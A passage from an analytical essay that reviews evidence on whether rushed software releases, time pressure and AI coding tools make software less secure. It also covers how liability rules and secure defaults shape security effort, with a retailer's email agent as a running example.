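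Frequent releases may even reduce the pressure on developers and security staff. Ruderman (2011), in *Rapid releases and security*, described Mozilla's move to faster releases from the inside. Developers felt less need to push half-finished features in before a deadline, because the next release was only six weeks away. Security staff no longer had to do twenty in-depth reviews in one month, and fewer people objected when they wanted to hold a feature back, because the delay was shorter. But he also noted that Mozilla put its security patches in a public repository weeks before most users received them, so attackers could study a patch to work out the flaw.

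Ruderman's account fits Austin's model well. In the earlier example with 40% of deadlines impossible, a developer took the shortcut because she would lose 2 points by taking it and an average of 2.4 by reporting a delay. If missing a release means waiting six weeks instead of a year, the penalty for lateness might drop from 4 to 3.2. She would then lose an average of 1.92 points (3.2 × 0.6) by reporting the delay, so honesty would be the better choice as long as she expects her colleague to be honest too. This only works if the next release really is close and the manager doesn't mind waiting for it, because a company that still punishes people for missing a six-week release has only given them more deadlines.

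These studies mostly concern updates to software that a team already knows, and none measures what happens when a company rushes to adopt a new system. When the retailer launches its agent, it makes one large decision about what the agent can access, and a good record of small updates doesn't make that decision safer. The retailer could still copy the method by having the agent draft replies for a clerk to send, then letting it send simple ones itself, and adding refunds only after it has worked well for a while. It would have something in use within weeks and could learn about failures while they did little harm.

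### When AI speeds up the work

DORA's own findings on AI fit poorly with the claim that speed and stability go together. In 2024, according to Encore (2026), DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The 2025 estimates, which RedMonk quotes, compare people with the same traits, environment and processes who use AI to different degrees. This accounts for some differences in skill, but the figures still rely on people's reports about their own teams.

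DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, wasn't surprised. He told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and "then stability kind of comes second". Google Cloud's official explanation (2025) is that AI produces more changes than weak testing and slow feedback can handle. If so, speed and stability rise together only when a team improves its checks at about the same rate as it speeds up.

A small rise in the failure rate can add many failures if the number of changes also grows. In a sample calculation by DORA, reported by the software news site InfoQ (2026), the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. For a team that makes 100 changes a year, that is one more failure. If AI also doubles the number of changes to 200, failures rise from 5 to 12. The same arithmetic applies to security gaps if a fixed share of changes introduces one.

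Some companies do try to expand their checks. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify responded to the extra code changes by altering how it tests, monitors and reverses them. Spotify has unusually strong engineers, so other companies may find this harder. In *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, Powell and Schmitt (2026) analysed more than 28 million runs of automated build and release software sold by their employer, CircleCI. Average throughput rose 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams. An average retailer that expects AI to make it both faster and safer may be relying on results from companies unlike it.

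### The rising cost of slow patching

The argument for speed became stronger in 2026 because AI models got much better at finding flaws. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on data from the monitoring company's customers, reports that the median cloud workload (a running application or service) had 4 serious, known, unfixed flaws in its third-party code in February and 16 in November. The count rose sharply from May. Many of the flaws were probably there in February too, but attackers can now read about them. Datadog also cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw.

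A delay that was tolerable in February could therefore do far more harm by November. Suppose that a company can fix each flaw in its agent's software as soon as the public learns of it. One company installs fixes the next day. Another puts them in its quarterly release, so each fix waits about 45 days on average. Multiplying the number of new flaws by the days each stays open gives a rough measure of exposure:

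| | 2 new flaws a month | 8 new flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the next day | 2 flaw-days | 8 flaw-days |
| Fixes in a quarterly release | 90 flaw-days | 360 flaw-days |

The slow company was always worse off, but the gap grows from 88 flaw-days a month to 352 even though the company works the same way as before. Some flaw-days are more dangerous than others, because attackers ignore most flaws and concentrate on a few. Still, when flaws arrive four times as often, a company has to repair them about four times as fast to keep its backlog the same size.

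Many organisations take much longer than a day to release fixes. In DORA's 2025 survey, 24% of respondents said a finished change reached users in less than a day, while 15% said it took more than a month. AI may also weaken the protection that Firefox seemed to get from unfamiliar code. If an attacker's model can study a new version in an afternoon, frequent changes won't delay the attacker for long, and quick repair will matter more.

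Faster release software won't fix this by itself. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that collected evidence directly from people working in the industry. The most persistent problems were limited time and security expertise, uncertainty about who was responsible, poorly coordinated processes, and tools that were hard to understand or fit into existing work. Being able to release an update in an hour makes little difference if nobody at the retailer knows whose job it is to update the agent.

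### Malicious updates

A company can also adopt new versions too quickly. Attackers sometimes take over a popular package and publish a malicious version, and the companies that install it first suffer most. One family of malicious code, Shai-Hulud, searches for the passwords and keys that give access to a company's cloud systems. Datadog found that 60% of organisations were running at least one dependency version less than 24 hours old, and that such versions appeared in 21% of cloud applications. A typical cloud application has more than a hundred dependencies, over half of which arrive indirectly through other packages, so its developers may not know they installed anything new.

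The automatic updates that help packages adopt fixes on the same day can bring in malicious versions just as fast. Datadog recommends a cooldown, which means waiting for a set period before installing a new version, because other users usually spot a hijacked package within a few hours. Even if the next-day company in the table waited three extra days for every update, including fixes, its exposure at 8 flaws a month would rise from 8 to 32 flaw-days, which is still less than a tenth of the quarterly company's 360.

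The company could do better by exempting urgent security fixes from the wait. It would then need someone to confirm that each fix is genuine, since an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix. Datadog's figures are a good argument against installing every new version immediately, but they do little to justify waiting months.

### Slow approval and shadow AI

Delay may also weaken security if employees don't wait for approval. Suppose the retailer's security staff spend six months reviewing the email agent. Meanwhile, clerks with a full inbox may paste customers' messages into a chatbot on their own phones. The company would avoid the agent's risks but take on those of a chatbot whose use it can't see. It could have limited the agent and logged its actions.

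Slow approval could plausibly push workers towards unauthorised tools, but there is little measured evidence that it does. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) cites research from MIT's NANDA project, which found that companies' own AI projects often fail and that this drives workers to unauthorised tools. This suggests the problem is official tools that don't work well, which faster approval wouldn't fix. The report also describes AI-written code piling up as it waits for manual security review. Such a backlog gives people a reason to bypass the reviewers, but the report gives no figure for how many do.

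A difference-in-differences study of companies that shortened their approval process could test the idea. Unapproved use would be hard to count, because employees have good reason to hide it and monitoring the company network won't detect use on their phones.

Even if slow approval turns out to drive shadow AI, a company doesn't have to hurry every review. The retailer could take a week to approve a basic chatbot with no access to its systems, which would give clerks a safer place to draft replies. It could spend longer reviewing the agent that can read the customer database.

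## The case that liability and defaults matter more than speed

A longer review makes the retailer's agent safer only if the retailer uses the extra time to restrict what the agent can access. The retailer may have little reason to do this, because it would pay the whole cost of an engineer to prevent a database theft, while customers would suffer much of the resulting fraud. People who stress liability expect even companies in a hurry to have good security when those companies pay for their own failures or when the safe setting is also the easiest one.

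### Who pays when security fails

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

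The American rule gave banks a reason to find out which protections worked. But the comparison covers only four countries, which surely differed in more than their rules on disputed withdrawals, and Anderson doesn't say how quickly banks in each country installed their machines. The example is good evidence that liability matters, but it can't show that it matters more than speed.

Sometimes the victim isn't a customer. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computer but probably wouldn't pay $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. A retailer has a similarly weak reason to stop attackers from hijacking its agent to send scam emails to strangers. In *Information Security and Externalities*, the security writer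 Bruce Schneier (2007) favoured liability because it makes whoever is best placed to fix a problem responsible for it.

Buyers can't easily solve the problem by choosing better products. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $2,000, so the owners of good cars won't sell. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. If retailers can't tell a secure agent from an insecure one, a supplier that spends more on security will struggle to charge for it. Certificates may not help much, because vendors who choose and pay their own evaluators tend to look for lenient ones. Lawfare's *Bad Code* similarly argues that ordinary users are too careless about security for their demands to produce better software.

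Anderson also explained why vendors rush. Many programs become more valuable as more people use them, and switching to another is expensive, so the first product to attract a large following may take the whole market. He thought it was perfectly rational for a vendor in such a market to decide that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The vendor also has to attract developers to write applications for its product, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, for example, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed something equally dangerous, so the controls often made no difference.

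If he is right, the same market pressures produce both haste and weak security. Vendors that hurry could be less secure than others even if hurrying did no harm, and forcing them to launch later wouldn't give them a reason to secure their products. This argument fits suppliers of AI agents better than the companies that buy them, since a retailer won't dominate its market by being the first to automate its email.

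### Selling first and fixing later

Early release isn't always bad for customers. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release software with bugs and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Supplying a patch costs about the same however many customers need it, because extra copies cost almost nothing.

Suppose a company can release a program now or test it for three more months. Each customer would gain $30 from having it sooner, but would lose $10 to a bug that the tests would have caught. Writing a patch after release costs $50,000.

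| Per customer | 2,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from three extra months of use | $30 | $30 |
| Trouble from the bug | −$10 | −$10 |
| Share of the cost of the patch | −$25 | −$5 |
| Net gain from early release | −$5 | +$15 |

The larger market favours the earlier, buggier release. A carmaker doesn't get this advantage, because it has to repair every car. If each repair costs $25, early release loses $5 per customer in both markets.

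Arora and his co-authors also concluded that a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so a careful launch can result from weak competition. A monopolist usually charges a high price and so sells to fewer people than could benefit. In the example, 10,000 people could benefit but the price limits sales to 2,000, so the monopolist waits. Society would do better with a lower price, 10,000 customers and an early release.

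When two firms compete in the model, the one with the more valuable product enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm invests more in patches and so provides better support. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* similarly compares software with physical goods. Its software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a comparable manufacturer would, but does more to fix them later. So the number of bugs at launch is a poor guide to how well a product will serve its buyers over several years.

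Vendors seem to respond to market pressure after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several vendors shared. They found that the time a vendor took to release a patch depended on its rivals and on companies in other markets that had the same flaw.

Users can also help find bugs. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, describe how automatic crash reports reduce the cost of finding and fixing errors, which is one reason to release early. Crash reports often miss security gaps. The retailer's agent has an account that can read too many records, but this doesn't make the agent crash, so no report is sent.

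A bigger difficulty is that a security failure can harm people outside the sale. In the example, each customer loses $10 to the bug and can insist on paying less for the program. If the bug also does $20 of harm per customer to other people, perhaps by leaking their records, early release to 10,000 customers still gains the company and its buyers $15 per customer. But it leaves society $5 worse off per customer. Competition between vendors won't correct this, but making them pay for the leaks might.

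### When paying more doesn't produce more care

*Patching the Cloud* complicates the case for liability. It compares a vendor whose customers run its software on their own computers with one that runs the software for them, as many suppliers of AI agents do. The second vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects, but in the model it releases earlier, with more defects, and fixes a smaller proportion of them. It also makes a larger profit.

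This contradicts the simplest version of the liability argument, in which a company that pays more for failures always takes more care. But running the software changes a vendor's business in other ways, so the model doesn't isolate the effect of liability. More defects also aren't always worse for society, because the vendor may still remove more of them than would be efficient.

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, compared liability with other policies more directly. In their model, a government can make vendors pay for customers' losses, make them pay customers' patching costs, or set security standards. The best choice depends partly on how common zero-day attacks are, in which attackers exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

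Making vendors liable for losses didn't improve welfare in the short run. In the long run, when vendors could invest in better security, this liability helped if zero-day attacks were rare enough, though in that case standards could work even better. If zero-day attacks were common and patching wasn't too expensive, the best policy was to make vendors pay part of the cost of patching. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a summary of this line of work, explains that a vendor facing claims for losses tends to set prices that discourage use, so fewer people benefit from the software.

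However, a vendor may spend more on security under liability even though customers end up worse off overall, and a government that cares mainly about leaked records might accept that. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) points out that improving security and compensating victims are different goals that often call for different laws.

Customers' behaviour matters as well. *Security Patch Management* finds that liability alone can't produce the best outcome unless the customer already installs patches as often as the vendor releases them, but that sharing costs may bring the two schedules together. Agents could raise the same problem, because a retailer would have less reason to restrict its agent's account if the supplier had to pay for every leak, and only the retailer can restrict that account.

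### How much security is worth buying

The most widely used model of a company's own decision comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has some information to protect and chooses how much extra to spend on protecting it:

net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Here *z* is the extra spending and *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds without it. *S* is the chance that an attack succeeds after the spending, and *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

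To get a number, the company needs to know how well spending works. One family of formulas that Gordon and Loeb consider is *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)ᵝ, where higher values of *α* and *β* make spending more effective. If *β* is 1, the best amount to spend is

*z* = (√(*vαL*) − 1)/*α*

or nothing, if that number is negative. Suppose a breach would cost the retailer $1 million and there is a 40% chance that someone attempts one, so *L* is $400,000. Half of attacks would succeed, and *α* is 0.00001, which means that spending $100,000 would halve the chance of success. The retailer should then spend $41,421, or 21% of its expected loss of $200,000. This reduces an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 35%.

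Gordon and Loeb proved that for this family of formulas, and for one other, the best amount to spend is below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Active Cyber (2026) still describes this figure as a planning benchmark. But the figure assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes, that the loss wouldn't be catastrophic, and that the company already has some security staff and tools, so extra protection has no new fixed cost.

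The 37% limit also depends on how spending reduces risk. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case that meets the original assumptions but where a company should spend close to 50%. When he relaxed a smoothness condition, the figure could approach 100%. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians have since extended the 37% rule to many more formulas, though not all. A retailer rarely knows which formula describes its defences, so it can't safely treat 37% as a maximum.

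The original model counts only the company's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later extension that adds the losses of other organisations and individuals. The effect can be large. Suppose a breach costs $2 million in total, with the other numbers unchanged, and the retailer bears only part of it:

| Share of the loss the retailer bears | Best spending for the retailer | Chance that an attack succeeds | Fixed cost that would stop all spending |
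|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | 25% | over $100,000 |
| 75% | $73,205 | 29% | over $53,590 |
| 50% | $41,421 | 35% | over $17,157 |
| 25% | $0 | 50% | already zero |

A retailer that bears a quarter of the loss spends nothing, even without a deadline. This is the liability argument in its purest form.

The last column accounts for the cost of delay. Gordon and Loeb note that a company will invest nothing if the fixed cost of getting started is large enough. Their model leaves out timing, but a delayed launch can act like a fixed cost. If restricting the account delays the agent by two weeks and costs the retailer $20,000 in staff savings, a retailer that bears half the loss will skip the work. One that bears the whole loss would do it even if the delay cost $90,000. In this example, greater liability makes the retailer willing to accept a much more expensive delay, but a large enough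 delay cost would still lead it to skip the work.

### Why secure defaults help a hurried team

A secure default can remove most of the fixed setup work. If the retailer's database logs queries by default, the deadline makes staff less likely to turn the log off, because doing so would take extra work. The default also saves effort overall, because a supplier designs it once, whereas 1,000 customers who each spent two days setting up a log would spend 2,000 days between them.

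Access limits are harder to provide by default. An account that starts with no permissions is safe but useless, so somebody has to work out which fields the agent needs. If that takes a day and granting access to everything takes one click, an engineer on a deadline is likely to grant everything. Windows NT had much the same weakness. A supplier could instead offer a ready-made account for email agents that reads only orders and delivery dates, and require a manager's approval for anything broader. An engineer in a hurry would then choose the narrow account because it was quicker.

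Suppliers choose the defaults, and liability can affect what they choose. A supplier that wants developers to adopt its agent has reason to make it work with everything immediately. It may also want to charge extra for logs. Anderson notes that the cheap version of a program is often the expensive version with some features disabled. A supplier that had to pay when its customers' data leaked would have more reason to include logs in every version.

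People who blame haste can accept most of this and still doubt that rushed teams will leave a secure default alone. Better defaults would remove much of the danger of rushing if teams kept them, but a deadline can still cause harm if a team turns one off because it blocks a feature due on Monday. Systems already in use are a separate problem, since they often keep their old settings when the default changes. Cloud storage and laws on connected devices have since provided practical tests of the theory.

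### Harm that a patch can't undo

Selling first and fixing later works well only if customers install the fix and the harm then stops. Many customers are slow to install fixes. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) describes a city where, after a security incident, an audit found 1,500 to 2,000 vulnerabilities, some almost a year old. A supplier that runs an agent on its own computers can avoid this delay by installing fixes itself. But the retailer has to change the setting on its administrator account, because an ordinary patch fixes bugs in the supplier's code and won't restrict the account.

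Agents fit the second condition poorly. When a word processor crashes, its users lose some work, and a patch prevents the next crash. But a patch can't recall records that an agent has already sent to a stranger, who may use them for years. The harm also grows with the number of actions completed before anyone notices the error. Suppose an agent issues 400 refunds a day and sends 1% of them to the wrong people. If the retailer takes ten days to notice, it has 40 refunds to recover. With a clerk who issued 40 refunds a day at the same error rate, it would have four.

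Some of this damage is repairable. The retailer can ask for the money back, and it can restore a deleted order if it kept a backup. Permanent harm changes the calculation behind early release. In the earlier example with 10,000 customers, releasing early gained $15 per customer after $5 for the patch. If permanent harm averages more than $20 per customer, waiting is better even if the patch is free. An agent that only drafts replies may stay well below that limit, since a clerk can correct a draft before anyone else reads it. An agent that can send out customer records may exceed it, so its controls need to work before it acts.

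Liability can still prevent permanent harm, because a company that expects to pay for a leak has a reason to avoid it. But someone has to establish what the agent did. If customers have to prove that it leaked their records, a retailer without logs is in much the same position as the British banks, and may even benefit from not knowing what happened. Making the retailer prove that its agent wasn't responsible gives its managers a reason to turn the log on before Monday, because a missing log could lose them the case.

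## Does time pressure itself make software less secure?

People who emphasize liability suspect that a company with little to lose from a breach would neglect security however much time it had. Software development is the best place to check whether deadlines themselves cause harm, because researchers have run experiments that gave some programmers less time than others. The results suggest that time pressure usually makes software worse. The evidence that it makes software less secure is weaker, because these studies mostly counted bugs and wrong answers.

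### What happens to work done in a hurry

Researchers who run experiments usually create pressure with a short time limit or a reward for finishing early. Those who study companies measure existing pressure with questionnaires or by comparing the agreed schedule with the original estimate. One of them, Cataldo, measured how unevenly projects completed their tasks from month to month, on the theory that people rush when many tasks fall in the same month. His model predicted 47% more defects at the highest level of unevenness than at the lowest. But work can also pile up because of poor planning, which may itself cause defects.

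Kuutila and colleagues counted the results of experiments and company studies that tested actual outcomes. Nine papers found lower quality under time pressure and three found higher quality. Two of those three results were so weak that chance could easily explain them, though some of the nine were weak too. Seven papers found that people worked more efficiently under pressure, two found a benefit only up to a point, and two found lower efficiency. Kuutila and colleagues warn that studies that find no effect may be less likely to be published.

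Mäntylä and Itkonen asked 130 students to test software by hand and gave some of them less time. The hurried students found fewer defects in total but more per hour, which suggests that quality falls because less time is spent on the work. By combining the work of several hurried testers, a company could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, although someone would have to remove the duplicates. Kuutila and colleagues likewise suspect that pressure generally lowers quality because people have less time or use less of it. If so, two people who each spend a rushed day checking the permissions of the retailer's agent may catch more than one person who spends two relaxed days, but allowing only one rushed day in total would be risky.

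People under pressure also drop checks altogether, as Austin's model predicts. Ciolkowski, Laitenberger and Biffl surveyed 226 people about software reviews, and 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, the most common answer. Verner and colleagues examined eight failed projects and found that an overly aggressive delivery date had led the team to omit quality checks in six of them. Because they studied only failed projects, they can't show how often teams skip checks and still succeed. Hale and colleagues, however, found no significant increase in defects when a company with well-defined processes sped up its projects.

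Experience may protect people from the effects of time pressure, but the evidence is mixed. In accounting, professionals performed better under time pressure while students performed worse. Ramanujan and colleagues gave 100 people short software maintenance tasks and found that pressure improved performance by 16% among those with little relevant knowledge and by 6% among those with a lot. They measured performance by how long people took, so the less knowledgeable group may have just taken less care.

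The type of task seems to matter more. An investigation at a telecommunications company attributed 40% of all defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for wrong or inefficient algorithms, but only 17% for missing or incorrect functions. Working out when an agent may issue a refund takes the kind of careful reasoning that algorithms require, so haste may cause more mistakes there than in connecting the agent to an inbox.

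Counting defects can also miss changes in their severity. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017), in *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions*, describe a study that found no overall increase in bugs after Firefox moved to faster releases, but more of the "showstoppers" that can hold up a release. They suspect that soft deadlines reduce or remove the harm from pressure, which fits Ruderman's account of Mozilla.

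Some of the harm may also be reversible. Staudenmayer and colleagues studied a large software company that began scheduling breaks after several weeks of development, with no coding and no set tasks. Teams with these breaks kept to their schedules better. A retailer that rushes out its agent for the holidays could similarly spend January on permissions and logs, as long as its managers don't fill the month with new features.

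None of the outcomes that Kuutila and colleagues counted measures security. A hurried tester who misses ordinary bugs will presumably miss some security flaws too. But these studies wouldn't count the retailer's missing log as a defect, so their defect counts could understate the harm to security.

### When AI makes coding faster

AI coding tools allow a different kind of test, because they let a team write much more code in a month without a deadline. If the code gets worse, the cause is the tool or the pace, and the team may have been under no time pressure.

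*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files and run tests. Teams can add a Cursor settings file to their project, and the researchers used that file's date as the adoption date. They found 806 adopters, most of which started between August 2024 and March 2025.

A fast-growing project may be more likely to try a new tool, and its code would have become more complicated even without it. He and colleagues therefore estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and activity, including monthly changes over the previous six months. They matched adopters with projects that had a similar probability and the same main programming language but never adopted Cursor. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects, some matched to several adopters.

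They then used a version of difference-in-differences designed for groups that adopt at different times. They used the comparison projects and the adopters' own records before adoption to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor. The estimated effect is the difference between what happened and that prediction.

In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as much code as expected. After two months the gain had disappeared. But two signs of technical debt stayed high:

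- Static-analysis warnings rose by 30.3% on average. These come from a program that reads code without running it and flags possible problems with reliability, maintenance or security. Some are false alarms.
- Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41.6%.

The extra warnings seem to have come mostly from the extra code. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. A team that wrote the same amount of code by hand would probably have had a similar number of warnings. This gives some support to the worry about haste, since a faster team can accumulate problems even if each line is no worse than before. As with DORA's findings, the remedy is to expand the checks as fast as the code grows.

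Messy code then slows down later work. Estimates by He and colleagues imply that a 42% rise in a project's complexity reduces the amount of code it adds the following month by about 22%, and that a 30% rise in warnings reduces it by about 14%. These figures come from separate calculations that probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

The slowdown from added complexity is too small to explain why the gain vanished. By the same estimates, Cursor nearly tripled the amount of code a project added, and complexity would have had to rise by more than 300% to offset that. He et al. think it likely that many developers were excited at first, grew frustrated when the AI handled tasks badly, and stopped using it. Projects still produced more code in months when someone was updating the Cursor settings. Some teams may therefore have given up the tool within two months but kept the complicated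 code it wrote.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used almost the same method to study coding agents that write whole sets of changes and submit them for approval. It compared 401 projects that had no sign of earlier AI coding tools with 606 matched projects, and separately compared 117 projects that already used an AI-assisted editor with 73 matched projects. The table gives the average changes after adoption in both studies. "Uncertain" means the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

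| Tool and projects | Code added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Coding agents, new to AI tools | +76.6% | +17.7% | +34.9% |
| Coding agents, earlier AI tools | −6.3% (uncertain) | +19.0% (uncertain) | +42.9% |

Six months later, projects that were new to AI tools had kept much of their gain and were still adding at least 49% more code than expected. So the fading that He and colleagues found isn't inevitable. Projects that already used AI produced no more code, but their code became more complicated.

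That last result calls for some caution because the group had only 73 projects for comparison. Its complexity was also unusually high two months before the projects began using agents, so the agents can't have caused that. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning". The 35% figure for projects new to AI is more reliable, though it too assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

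Companies may get different results from open-source projects. He et al. point out that compulsory reviews and dedicated testers could catch problems before they build up. But a company can also require its staff to keep using a tool that volunteers would abandon. Both studies compare adopters with non-adopters, and neither shows what happens when a manager halves the time for reviews. Both also cover tools from 2024 and 2025, and more capable models might write simpler code or more of it.

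### Do written instructions for agents help?

Some teams give their agents written instructions, such as coding standards or a rule to run certain checks before finishing. A basic set may take only a few pages. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the projects in the coding-agent study and separated those that had saved instructions or settings for AI tools from those that had not. Among projects new to AI, the difference was large:

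| Average change after adopting agents | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Code added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Projects with instructions added more code and had smaller increases in complexity and warnings. This looks like good evidence that speed and quality can rise together, and perhaps that a low-effort control accounts for much of the difference.

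However, careful teams may be more likely to write instructions, and they may also review changes more strictly and test more thoroughly. In that case, a careless team that copied their instructions would gain little. Across the whole sample, projects with instructions were more popular and busier before they adopted agents. They may also have used better AI models, but the researchers couldn't observe which models each project used.

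Another problem is that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues checked for instructions at the end of the study, in November 2025. Among the projects new to AI that had instructions by then, only 3.8%, or about seven projects, had them before the month they adopted agents. Most of the others wrote them at the same time or later. The researchers point out that the comparison understates the benefit of instructions if teams wrote them because their code was getting worse. But it could overstate the benefit if teams mainly wrote instructions when the agents were already working well.

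The gap could also be partly luck. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of the likely size of random error. If we treat the two groups' estimates as independent, the difference in complexity is about 1.3 times its standard error, and the difference in warnings is about 0.8 times. This check is rough because both groups shared the same comparison projects. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, which seems right.

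Instructions take so little effort to write that a team could reasonably write some anyway, but it should expect to revise them. In a separate sample of 441 company projects, 73.8% of the instruction and settings files never changed after the first save. If the retailer wrote instructions when its agent only answered questions about deliveries, they may not cover the refunds the retailer added later.

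### From messy code to security flaws

Warning counts and code complexity don't measure breaches. The studies of AI coding tools combined security warnings with warnings about other matters, and an attacker can't exploit a badly named variable. Simple code can also be insecure, since an engineer can give an agent an administrator account in one line. A 35% rise in complexity therefore doesn't imply a 35% rise in security risk.

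There are still reasons to expect a connection. People who struggle to follow a program are more likely to miss a security flaw in it, and a team that neglects tests probably neglects security tests too. Siavvas, Tsoukalas and colleagues, in *Technical debt as an indicator of software security risk*, found that measures of technical debt could help predict how many security alerts 210 open-source Java projects had relative to their size. But the alerts, like many of the debt measures, came from static analysis, so the finding may partly show that code which triggers one kind of automated warning also triggers another.

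Apostolidis, Siavvas and colleagues repeated the exercise with 414 popular Java projects in *On the capacity of Technical Debt to indicate security issues*. Projects with a larger share of high-debt code had lower security scores, but the correlation was weak. The researchers define a weak correlation as one between 0.1 and 0.3, so one ranking accounts for at most 9% of the variation in the other. For example, Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, had a larger share of high-debt components than another program called Dubbo (13.7% against 6.5%) but a better security score (0.40 against 0.30).

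Apostolidis and colleagues found a clearer link between messy code and security alerts when they looked at individual components. Component size may partly explain this, because they counted the total security alerts in each component. A component with 2,000 lines has more room for both messy code and alerts than one with 200.

Records of real vulnerabilities provide better evidence than automated alerts. *Predicting Vulnerable Code Changes Using Technical Debt Indicators* (Halepmollasi and Tosun, 2025) compared code changes with known vulnerabilities in six projects and found a significant association with technical debt. Studies of complexity have had mixed results. *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) cites a study of 52 Firefox releases that found a correlation of just over 0.5 between complexity and vulnerabilities, and a Microsoft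 study that found no significant connection.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that tidying up code makes it safer. Apostolidis and colleagues describe an experiment by Gigante and colleagues in which people followed one tool's advice to improve code quality, and a second tool checked for security flaws. There was some overlap, but the experimenters concluded that fixing security problems requires more than general tidying. A company that schedules time to reduce technical debt after a rushed launch should set aside some of that time for security.

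### Flaws in AI-written code

Studies that look directly for security flaws in AI-written code report widely varying rates. Those summarised in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found flaws in from about 25% to at least 62% of samples. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples failed, and newer or larger models did no better. It also cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public projects whose developers credited AI tools, in which 12.1% of files had at least one detectable weakness.

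Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of task. In an early test of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, researchers chose programming tasks in which serious security mistakes are common, and about 40% of the resulting programs had exploitable flaws. The rate found in ordinary files is lower because many perform only low-risk tasks, such as arranging text on a page. Developers may also fix some flaws before they save a file. But automated scanners miss many problems, including access rights that are broader than a program needs.

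These percentages don't show that AI made the code less secure, because a person might have made the same mistakes. Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But He and colleagues note that other experiments reached different conclusions, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research that found no significant increase in vulnerabilities.

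The overconfidence may matter more than the average number of flaws. A programmer who thinks the code is safe has little reason to delay a launch for a review. Deadlines could make this worse, because checking the AI's work is easy to skip when the code already seems to run. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies both the deadline and the use of AI.

Producing more code can also add weaknesses, even if the share of files that contain one stays the same. Suppose that 12% of a team's files contain a weakness whether people or AI write them. If AI helps the team produce 177 files in the time it used to take to write 100, in line with the 77% gain among projects new to AI, the number of files with a weakness rises from 12 to about 21. The team would need to catch the weaknesses in nearly half of those 21 files to get back to 12.

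### How long flaws stay open

The harm from a flaw also depends on how long it lasts. In *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items*, Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta (2020) tracked problems in two industrial systems and 31 open-source ones. Bugs tended to disappear faster than vulnerabilities, probably because users notice bugs sooner.

Javan Jafari and colleagues also found slow repairs in borrowed packages, and Cyentia found year-old flaws in most organisations. But none of this evidence shows whether flaws from rushed projects last longer than flaws from unhurried ones.

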